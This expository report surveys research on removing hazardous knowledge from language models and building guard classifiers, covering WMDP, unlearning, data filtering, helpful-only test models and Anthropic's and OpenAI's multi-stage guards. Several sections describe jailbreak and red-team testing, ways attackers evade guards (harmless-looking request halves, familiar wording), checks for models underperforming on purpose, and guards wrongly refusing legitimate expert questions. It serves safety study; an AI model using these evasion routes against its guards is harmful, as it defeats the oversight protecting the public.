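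Unlearning requires text for the model to forget, as well as questions. For cybersecurity, Li and colleagues collected text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much usable offensive detail it contained, and kept those rated 9 or 10. Unlearning the offensive material therefore depended on another model that could recognise it.

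For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the WMDP questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped to write WMDP, set up a form to apply for access to this collection. Applicants must name their institutions and everyone who might see the papers, and agree not to pass them on. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 24,500 entries in the collection. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so anyone can already find them one at a time. The application process mostly protects the experts' selection, from which an attacker would learn where to look. Li and colleagues also recognised that WMDP might "inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use".

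Many of WMDP's biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a correct answer may reflect memorisation rather than understanding. The test doesn't measure whether a model can combine facts into a plan or help someone through a long project. Its questions also stay the same as threats change. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

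### Testing a model without its refusals

When a model refuses a tester's dangerous question, the tester learns that the safeguard worked, but not what the model could have done if a jailbreak had got past the safeguard. Testers therefore need more than one version of the same model.

| Version | Safeguards switched off | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | None | How well all the safeguards work together |
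| The trained model alone | Guard models | How well the model itself refuses |
| Helpful-only model | Guard models and the training to refuse | What the model is capable of |

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for all three versions of a 2026 OpenAI model. OpenAI switched off its biology classifiers for the tests. One task was about getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The version OpenAI intended to launch refused outright. The helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before, though it relied on a known approach that would be inconvenient in practice. Testing only the launch version would have missed this ability.

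After the system's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards with benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts. The system answered 99% of the benign prompts correctly and refused 66% of the high-risk ones, whereas the best systems refuse more than 90%. Making such a test requires someone who can write convincing dangerous requests and tell which ones are really high-risk.

OpenAI tests the trained model alone for a different reason: to learn whether it can resist attacks without the classifiers used in production. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests on a new model, reports jailbreak tests run this way. Other models, which OpenAI had instructed to act as attackers, wrote many of the prompts, including some on biology. Half of the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the model could not have learned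 that attacker's habits in training.

In longer conversations, the attackers in OpenAI's tests could read each answer and change their approach. OpenAI scored the answers by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. This is harder than checking for a refusal, because a model can agree to help and still give a useless answer. Whether a person or a model does the scoring, it requires enough knowledge of the subject to tell useful answers from useless ones.

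Anthropic uses helpful-only models extensively in its own biological and chemical tests. In September 2026, it published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its Fable 5.1 model with fewer restrictions for vetted users. Refusals had lowered the scores in red teaming, in automated tests about known biological weapons, and in uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. Anthropic therefore took several of these scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training. It used the final version for its automated tests on novel weapons.

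The same approach can reveal changes between models. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign and found that the helpful-only version was far from able to run one by itself, while the fully trained version refused. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model's helpful-only version was more capable than Opus 5 on the test. Anthropic could not have measured that increase by counting refusals.

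Tests on a helpful-only model may underestimate what the final model can do. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, and Anthropic thinks it may have been more prone than the final model to some errors of judgement, such as presenting overoptimistic plans. Developers can look for signs that a test underestimates a model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes having another model check 1,000 records of dangerous-capability tests, including some from a helpful-only snapshot, for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort.

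### Why the testers need to be experts

Even when a model cooperates fully, testers have to judge whether its answers are right. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that proved to be guesses. The model described practical obstacles as no problem until someone challenged it, then readily changed the plan. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others kept working from them. A tester without expert knowledge could therefore overestimate the danger of a plan that would never have worked.

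Such a tester could also underestimate the model. Anthropic asked some of its science fellows, who were new to red teaming, to attempt the same kind of task as the outside experts. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information.

Expert judgements also affect how a company classifies its model. Anthropic has one risk threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and another for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new ones. As a precaution, it treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, but not the second. Its reasons for not applying the second include the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch.

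Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few specialists in the world could provide). Biologists gave a median of 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. A different panel might have reached a different result, because there were so few experts and they disagreed so widely.

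Automated tests are easier to repeat, but they also need experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a virology test that includes images, and Anthropic could interpret that score only because human experts had taken the test and averaged 22.1%. Anthropic plans to drop another test, about evading checks on DNA orders, because it doubts that the scores reflect whether the designs would work. The automatic scoring could reject a design that might work and accept one that would not.

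Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, also criticized expert exercises when he discussed Anthropic's tests of the next version in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that graders estimated teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the second biology threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it, and he doubted that these exercises would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

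### If every version were filtered

A developer that filtered all its models could still find out what they can do by training and testing helpful-only versions of them. But it would lose some things that testers and safeguard builders now use.

Without an unfiltered model for comparison, a developer could not tell from a low WMDP score whether the filter had worked. Chen and colleagues could attribute the drop on WMDP to their filter because they had also trained a matching model without it. Otherwise, the filtered model's score of 30.8% could just as well have meant that the model was weak in general.

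The developer would also find it harder to produce realistic harmful examples. A helpful-only model isn't trained to refuse, but if it has never learned the facts, it may write harmful documents that are vague or wrong. A classifier could score well on these and still miss accurate ones. Attacker models and automatic graders could also be less reliable. For example, a grader might rate confident nonsense as dangerous or fail to recognize a correct answer. Chen and colleagues didn't try building their filter without a knowledgeable helpful-only model, so the size of this loss is unknown.

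Testers would also have less warning of what other developers' models can do. Testing an unfiltered model shows roughly which abilities a given amount of training produces, including in models from less cautious developers. It also gives some idea of what an attacker might restore by retraining a filtered open-weight model.

Removing hazardous knowledge might also weaken defensive research. In a test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner organisation gave five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using language models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Independent graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. But the exercise didn't measure how much of the model's help depended on hazardous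 knowledge. A filtered model that could read the relevant papers might have done nearly as well.

The loss probably varies by subject. Li and colleagues expected that a model could forget the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping develop countermeasures. They were less hopeful about cybersecurity, where they thought most knowledge was useful for both attack and defence.

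### A few controlled models and experts

The public model doesn't need hazardous knowledge for any of this work. Li and colleagues proposed giving ordinary users the unlearned model and letting approved red-teamers, security professionals and virology researchers use the unrestricted one. In the Anthropic study, a helpful-only model wrote the harmful test documents, and a small classifier then scanned the training data. None of those documents had to be in the filtered data used to train the final model. Outside testers such as SecureBio already work with versions that the public can't use.

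This is a good answer for building and testing safeguards. Developers do most of that work before release, with a limited number of people, and experts have time to check the results. A developer can restrict a helpful-only model to a few machines and staff, which isn't possible for a product with millions of users.

A helpful-only model with full knowledge, or a canary trained on harmful documents, would be very useful to a thief, so the developer has to protect it better than the public model. Experts also have to keep updating the tests, since tests written for old threats can miss new ones. A small developer without such experts may have to rely on public proxies like WMDP, despite their gaps.

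The unrestricted model must also keep up with the public one, or testing it will be of little use for measuring current capabilities. A developer that uses unlearning can do this at little expense by keeping a copy of the original model. The effects of filtering last longer, but filtering happens before training, so a developer that also wants an unfiltered version may have to pay for a second training run. Anthropic currently avoids that expense by using one set of weights for everyone. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public and vetted versions are the same underlying model with different safeguards. With that design, any knowledge that Anthropic filtered out of the public model would also be missing from the one it gives to approved researchers.

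## What a model can still recognise after removal

In *Filtering vs finetuning*, Jeff Wu, whose job included fine-tuning language models, argued in 2021 that a model should first learn about a harm and then learn how to respond to it. Wu used racism as an example. If a developer removes racist documents from the training data, a user can still ask the model for an essay defending a racist claim, and the model may be able to write one by generalising from other essays and similar claims. Wu preferred to keep the documents in pretraining and then fine-tune the model to argue against the claim.

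He expected this approach to work better as models improved. A model that generalises well can work out what a racist essay should contain without having read one, which makes filtering less effective, but it also needs fewer fine-tuning examples to learn the right response.

Wu also had reservations. Fine-tuning needs high-quality examples, probably produced with human help, and someone has to decide what the right behaviour is, whereas a developer that filters can be cautious and remove too much. He compared his approach to teaching a child about racism instead of sheltering the child from it, but called the analogy "very imperfect". He had no strong opinion on what developers should do at the time, and he reported no experiments. His example was a racist essay, which, unlike a weapon, does harm through the attitude it spreads and doesn't need facts that are hard to obtain.

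### Filtering out toxic text

The first large experiments on this question were about toxic language, meaning profane, insulting or threatening text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4, a public collection of web pages, and the Pile, a public collection that combines 22 sources, including books and research papers. An existing classifier gave each document a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and the researchers removed all documents that scored above a threshold. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

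To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned all the models on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, then tested them on new examples. Filtered and unfiltered models therefore had the same chance to learn the task after pretraining. In the table of selected results, the third and fourth columns show average changes relative to the unfiltered model, and the last column shows the score on the hardest test, a set of adversarial examples of hate speech.

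| Training text | Share of text kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity | Score on the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | – | – | 84.2 |
| C4, medium filter | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | 81.9 |
| C4, strictest filter | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | 75.6 |
| C4, least toxic text removed | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | 85.7 |
| The Pile, unfiltered | 100% | – | – | 84.1 |
| The Pile, strictest filter | 60.1% | −31.1% | −2.7% | 81.3 |

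Filtering reduced both toxic output and the ability to identify toxicity, but it reduced toxic output about ten times as much. After the strictest filter, the models were still fairly good detectors on average, but the loss was uneven. On C4, that filter lowered scores by less than 2 points on each of the two easiest tests and by 8.6 points on the hardest. A guard model has the most trouble with cases like those in the hardest test, where someone has tried to make harmful text hard to spot.

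The strictest filter also removed about 40% of the training text, which could have weakened the models in general. Other results from the same study suggest that losing this much text wasn't the main cause. A filter for low-quality writing improved the models' ability to identify toxicity by about 2%, despite removing up to 55% of C4. Longpre and colleagues also took whole sources out of the Pile. Removing the books (about 7% of the text) lowered the identification score by 1.3%, while removing a collection of biomedical papers twice that size lowered it by only 0.2%. The books contained much more toxic language than the other sources.

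### Adding toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that created WMDP, added toxic text to the training data instead of removing it. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and text from 4chan, an online forum with few rules and a lot of abuse. They raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points while keeping the amount of clean text the same. As the toxic share rose, the models got steadily better at detecting whether a passage was toxic.

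Li and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe on each of the models' attention heads, small components that help a model relate the words in a text to one another. In the model with 25% toxic data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average than in the model with none. More importantly, the model with toxic data had more heads that were especially good at separating toxic from harmless text.

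Their explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has room for, so some concepts end up sharing space. If each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activation vectors, a simple measure shows how much it overlaps with the others:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| among all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are vectors of length 1 in the directions of the two concepts. The dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. For the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the result is 0.6. It is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical directions. In a tiny model Li and colleagues built to test the idea, patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is entangled with a harmless concept, a detector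 that uses the toxicity direction will tend to raise false alarms about that concept, and suppressing toxicity will damage the harmless concept too.

The team then tried to make the models less toxic. Their main method, steering, shifts the activity of selected attention heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. They also tried supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives average toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

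| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |

The model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. This supports Wu's argument, although the gain was very small for supervised fine-tuning, the treatment closest to his proposal. On a second set of prompts, most of the benefit disappeared when the comparison accounted for damage to the model. Medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean model left them about equally bad at predicting ordinary text, with nearly the same toxicity scores (14.28 and 13.33, respectively).

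Steering worked best when about 10% of the training data was toxic, and its benefit began to shrink above that share. Without steering, an automated jailbreak succeeded on about 80% of prompts against both the model trained on clean data and the one trained with toxic data. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% against the clean model and 38.5% against the other, but with only 200 prompts, that difference could be due to chance.

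### Models that never learned medicine

Toxic language is mainly a matter of how people use ordinary words, while hazardous knowledge depends on specialised facts. Medicine is a closer comparison, which makes the January 2026 experiments by Rathi and Radford more relevant to guards. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and removed medical text in three different ways:

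- Document filtering drops every document that a classifier marks as medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in place for the model to read, but the model gets no training in predicting them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Filtering by token is more precise than filtering by document because medical language is scattered widely. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that the classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still lets through medical phrases in documents about other things.

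To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown increased with model size for both methods, reaching about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal in the largest models. An unfiltered model would predict medical text as well as one trained with token removal after about one seven-thousandth of the training. This doesn't mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times fewer facts, since models learn the most early in training.

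The filtered models also did badly on medical knowledge, scoring close to chance on two sets of exam questions. Outside medicine, they did not do noticeably worse than the unfiltered model, except that the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms, while all three filtered models answered as though a cold were a low temperature.

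The filtered models could still distinguish medical text from other text. Rathi and Radford trained a linear probe on each model to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. The probes on filtered models were only slightly less accurate than those on unfiltered ones, and the gap closed as the models got larger. A model can therefore lose nearly all its useful knowledge of a subject and still process text on that subject differently enough for a probe to detect.

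The probes learned what counted as medical from about 2 million tokens with labels from a more knowledgeable model. A developer building a guard from a filtered model would need labelled examples too. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses this distinction when generating a response.

### Teaching the filtered models to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested that directly with refusal training. They fine-tuned their largest chat-trained models to refuse common health questions while still answering ordinary requests. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the whole procedure three times.

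| Training data | New medical questions | New ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline rate of refusal | Few refusals |
| Token removal | About twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Document filtering | Refusal rate close to that for ordinary requests | Many refusals |

This is evidence that a model does not have to know a subject to refuse questions about it. But only token removal produced the improvement. The model with document filtering learned the task badly and refused many requests it should have answered. That is a concern because the filters EleutherAI and Anthropic tested on proxies for weapons knowledge both remove whole documents.

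The problem with document filtering may come partly from how the models had to refuse. In a second version of the experiment, Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse with a single special token instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. Token removal again gave the best results.

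Neither version included a medical question that the model was supposed to answer, so a model that recognised the subject and refused everything about it would get a perfect score.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

These results seem to conflict with the toxicity experiments, in which removing text on a harm made models worse at recognising it. Rathi and Radford attribute the difference to the models' training data. A model trained without medical text can distinguish it from other text because it is unfamiliar. A model trained without toxic text has still seen most of the words in an insult in harmless settings, so it has to identify toxicity from how the writer uses them.

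If this explanation is right, the filtered models should have trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The models were about equally good at separating either subject from non-medical text, but the token-filtered models were much worse than the unfiltered one at separating the two subjects from each other. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several subjects within the forget domain.

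The result fits their explanation that the models relied on unfamiliarity, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the models merely lacked the knowledge for a finer distinction. Someone who has never studied medicine, for example, might struggle to sort papers into neurology and infectious disease because they don't know the terms. A more direct test would be to ask the models about a harmless subject that the filter had also removed and see whether they refused. The refusal experiment didn't test this, because its ordinary requests covered familiar subjects.

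The differences between the methods give the explanation some further support. The document-filtered models were better than the token-filtered ones at distinguishing the two medical subjects, perhaps because they had seen stray medical phrases in other documents. These phrases may also have blurred the line between medical and ordinary text, which would help to explain the poor refusals. The loss-masking results are harder to explain, because those models had no training in predicting medical tokens either, yet they refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Seeing the tokens at all may be what makes them familiar.

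The result may also depend on model size. Rathi and Radford reported the test with neurology and infectious disease only for the smallest models, which have 61 million parameters. Small token-filtered models were also worse at separating medical from non-medical text, but that weakness disappeared in larger ones. The weakness with finer distinctions could disappear in larger models too.

### Recognising a subject and judging harm within it

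A guard may have to both recognise that a request is about a certain subject, such as infectious disease, and judge which requests about that subject are dangerous. The three earlier questions about a disease all belong to one subject, but only the one about making it worse is harmful.

The medical experiments are good evidence that a model can recognise a subject after filtering, but much weaker evidence that it can judge harm. Distinguishing neurology from infectious disease should be easier than judging harm because the two fields use quite different words, while a question about vaccine research and a disguised question about making a disease worse could use nearly the same words. If a filtered model can't sort topics, it seems unlikely to be able to judge harm without further training.

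A guard that could recognise only the subject would have to treat all three questions alike. Blocking them all might be acceptable for a customer-service chatbot, which has no reason to discuss pathogens, but it would be a serious loss for a general assistant that scientists use.

A guard that relied on unfamiliarity would also repeat the filter's mistakes. EleutherAI's broad keyword list, for example, could flag harmless papers on vaccines, and a model trained without them might find them as unfamiliar as a paper about making a disease worse. A more precise filter would leave the vaccine papers in, which would help the model separate harmful text from harmless text. But to build that filter, the developer would already need a classifier that could tell harmful papers from harmless ones on the same subject, and could use that classifier as the guard.

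A model that relies on unfamiliarity as a sign of harm could also miss dangerous requests. An attacker might describe a dangerous task in everyday language or in the terms of a neighbouring subject that the filter had left alone. Every word would then be familiar, as in an insult, and the harm would lie in how the words were combined. The toxicity experiments may be the better guide to such cases, and in those experiments filtering weakened detection most on the adversarial examples. They are still an imperfect guide, because recognising an insult rarely takes scientific knowledge, while judging a disguised biology question might depend more heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

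Filtering could still make a separate guard's work easier. Rathi and Radford point out that an advanced model without knowledge of a subject would have to reason at length to complete a dangerous task. A guard that could read this reasoning would have much more information than the request alone provides. They don't test the idea, and it would work only if the guard understood the subject well enough to follow the reasoning.

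### Using unsafe data on purpose

Some researchers have taken up Wu's approach by keeping unsafe data and controlling how the model uses it. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (June 2026), Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues introduced SafeMoE, which adds several small sets of trainable weights, called experts, to an ordinary model. They trained each expert only on unsafe answers from one category of harm, such as cybercrime or economic crime. Then they froze the experts and trained a router that chooses two of them to combine at each layer for every token.

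The router learned from only 800 examples of safe but informative answers. If a user wants to dump industrial wastewater in a river, such an answer would explain the dangers and discourage the plan without giving harmful details. The experts are meant to supply knowledge of the subject, and the router is meant to combine them so that the answers are safe.

With 18 experts, SafeMoE raised the share of safe answers from 17.4% for the original 7-billion-parameter model to 90.8%. Informativeness, which another model scored from 1 to 10, rose from 5.6 to 8.1. To test whether the unsafe data mattered, Hashemzadeh and colleagues built versions with four experts and varied the experts' training data. They gave the router the same 800 examples each time. The table gives averages over four categories of harm.

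| What the experts learned from | Safe answers | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed refusal message | 99.5% | 5.2 |
| General data on medicine, cybersecurity, finance and mental health | 15.7% | 2.0 |
| Unsafe answers | 83.5% | 7.5 |
| 8,000 safe and informative answers | 88.2% | 8.2 |

Experts trained on refusals gave safe answers that were of little use. Training on unsafe data produced much more informative answers, but training on a large set of safe answers worked better still. When safe experts had only the same 800 examples, their share of safe answers fell to 73.1%, so the main advantage of unsafe data was that the researchers could get plenty of it. Hashemzadeh and colleagues don't claim that unsafe data is better than harmless data on the same topics, and the general knowledge in their comparison didn't closely match the categories of harm.

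SafeMoE also refused only 1.86% of a set of safe questions that models often refuse by mistake. But this shows only that it usually responds well, because the judges scored the safety and quality of its answers and didn't ask it to label requests as harmful or harmless. A model can answer a dangerous question safely without identifying it as dangerous, for example by giving everyone the same careful advice.

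SafeMoE also keeps all the knowledge that filtering is meant to remove. Anyone with access to the weights could bypass the router and use the unsafe experts directly, so Hashemzadeh and colleagues restrict the model's release. SafeMoE is therefore a poor substitute for filtering in open-weight models.

### Recognition after unlearning

Unlearning could affect recognition differently from filtering, because the model has already learned the subject before unlearning begins. A search found no study that unlearned a hazardous subject and then directly tested whether the model could still classify requests as harmful or harmless. Two studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence.

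Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, found that a method suited to dangerous knowledge works badly on toxicity. Using the same kind of training as for dangerous knowledge, they reduced toxic output by only 2–3%. They did better, with reductions of 6–24%, by first training probes to detect toxicity at several layers and then changing the model so that those probes had nothing to detect. Their forget loss is:

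forget loss = average over toxic texts of the sum over chosen layers of (M · p)²

M is the model's activation vector for the last token of the text at one layer, and p is the toxicity probe's direction at that layer. If M is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then M · p is 3 and this layer adds 9 to the loss. Training might move M to (0, 4), which is at right angles to p. The layer then adds nothing to the loss, and the original probe no longer detects toxicity along that direction.

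Atil and colleagues' unlearning method deliberately removes a signal that a detector could use. DPO, by contrast, was found in earlier research to leave the internal directions for toxicity largely in place while the model learns to avoid using them. Atil and colleagues judged their method by how toxic the models' output was, which doesn't show whether the models had lost the ability to recognise toxicity. A new probe might still detect it along another direction.

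RMU pushes the model's activations for all text on the forget domain towards the same point, so a probe might recognise the subject very easily afterwards, even if it could no longer separate harmful questions from harmless ones.

In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (August 2026) came closer to testing whether a model can judge harm within a subject. They collected 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same concept, covering 68 concepts such as cybersecurity, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access) and disinformation. They fine-tuned four models on both halves of every pair, then used four methods, including RMU, to make them unlearn only the harmful half.

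The main measure, contextual separation, is the average helpfulness of a model's answers to the harmless questions minus the average harmfulness of its answers to the harmful ones. A model that scored 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmfulness would have a separation of 0.6. A model that had become useless on the whole concept might score 0.1 on both, for a separation of 0. A test that measured only forgetting would rate the second model higher.

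The methods made the models less likely to repeat harmful material, but they had limited success in separating it from harmless material. Kale and Harris tested gradient ascent by comparing each model's answers with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more similar wording. In a 3-billion-parameter model, unlearning cut the score from 0.68 to 0.12 for harmful questions and from 0.70 to 0.09 for harmless ones, even though the method kept training the model on the harmless half. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the score for harmless questions fell from 0.68 to 0.12. Similar wording is a crude measure of a good answer, but losses this large suggest that the models had lost the ability to discuss the concept at all.

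For comparison, Kale and Harris fine-tuned two of the original models on the harmless half alone, and these separated the two uses better than the unlearned models did. This favours leaving harmful examples out over trying to remove them later. But the original models could already have learned about harmful uses in pretraining, so this isn't a full test of filtering. The unlearned models' performance depended more on the concept and the model than on the unlearning method, so a developer couldn't assume that a result from one subject would hold in another.

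These scores also measure a model's answers, which a guard doesn't have to give. A model that can no longer explain a cybersecurity technique might still be able to label a request for it as dangerous. The pairs leave out explicitly malicious topics such as bioterrorism, so they provide little evidence about the subjects that developers most want to remove from their models.

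## How much a guard model has to know

A guard model on a public service has to allow some questions about a subject and block others, which the filtered medical models did not have to do. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built such guards, in enough detail to show where hazardous knowledge is involved.

### From written rules to a working guard

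Like Anthropic's filter for training data, the guard starts from a constitution. The version for chemical weapons lists harmful activities, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. It refers to the schedules of an international treaty for the chemicals. Someone who read the constitution would learn which activities worry Anthropic, but not how to carry them out.

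The hazardous detail enters at the next step, when a helpful-only model writes requests that fit each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

Anthropic then fine-tunes two classifiers on the synthetic examples. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the protected model writes it and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway. Both worked best when Anthropic started from a base model. Models already trained to be harmless did worse, probably because that training reflected a different idea of harm. The finished guard therefore has whatever chemistry knowledge the base model gained in pretraining, plus whatever it learned from the synthetic examples.

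Including the harmless examples made the guard more than 40% better at catching attacks when Sharma and colleagues held false alarms to the same limits. The guard therefore needs knowledge of ordinary chemistry as well as dangerous chemistry, and a base model might be a poor place to start if a broad filter had removed both.

Anthropic's first prototype blocked conversations at very cautious thresholds. An estimated 183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a domain. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for any commercial product.

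For the next version, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. With this guard, the system blocked 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The guard increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 19 of 5,000 sampled real conversations (0.38%).

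That average hides a large difference between users. The guard raised false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the general exam, and on 26% of much harder chemistry questions written to test experts. Larger guards generally did better on both sets at the same level of protection, and Sharma and colleagues conclude that the problem is limited capability, which bigger guards can overcome. But a larger model usually knows more chemistry and also reasons better, so this result doesn't show whether the guard lacked knowledge or reasoning ability.

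### A million requests

The guard in the earlier scoring example raised mostly false alarms once harmful requests were rare, and adding a second guard is one way to reduce them. The table illustrates this with invented figures. It assumes a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a first guard that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A second guard checks only the requests the first one flagged. It catches 95% of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

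| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the first guard | 95 | about 5,000 | about 2% |
| Flagged by both guards | about 90 | about 50 | about 64% |

If the first guard blocked everything it flagged, it would stop 95 harmful requests but deny about 5,000 people a legitimate answer. Passing the flagged requests to a second guard removes nearly all the false alarms but misses five more harmful requests. Because the second guard checks only about one request in 200, the developer can use more compute on each, by making the guard larger or giving it the whole conversation or reference material. The second guard would probably do worse in practice than in the table, because the requests that the first guard gets wrong tend to be difficult.

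Anthropic moved to this design in its next system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The older system had judged requests and answers separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless by itself. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. This was safer but took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run the classifier less often.

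| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for requests and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

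The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. It also has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, so the difference between it and the two systems above it could be due to chance.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real traffic. The first stage passed about 5.5% of it to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At those rates, a million requests would lead to about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. If only 100 of the million were harmful, as in the illustration, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes.

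The two stages don't need the same knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage in OpenAI's system decides only whether a conversation is about biology, and a model that uses more compute then judges the ones that are. Filtered models could still recognise a subject well, so a first stage like OpenAI's may need very little hazardous knowledge. The second stage has the harder task of deciding which biology is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage has a harder job than OpenAI's because it looks for harm from the start. In either design, a harmful request that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

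### Guards that read a policy

A trained guard has its rules built into its weights, so changing the rules means training it again. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that instead take a written policy from the developer along with the text to be judged. The model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The developer can change what the guard blocks by editing the policy.

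Such a guard can draw on the signs of danger described in its policy and on the model's own knowledge, which it needs to understand those signs. A short policy might be to block any work that would make a disease worse, leaving the guard to determine whether an experiment presented as vaccine research would do that. A longer policy could list the features that distinguish such work from real vaccine research, and EleutherAI's open-book test suggests that even a filtered model could use the list. But a detailed policy is itself sensitive, and users might try to get the guard to reveal it.

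Written instructions don't seem to replace training examples completely. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that guards they trained from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from a prompt, even when the prompt contained 32 examples. A guard can learn from labelled examples how to classify cases that the rules describe only loosely.

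### Guards that read the protected model

The first stage of Anthropic's newer system isn't a separate language model at all. It is a linear probe that reads the activity of the model it protects. At each token, the probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

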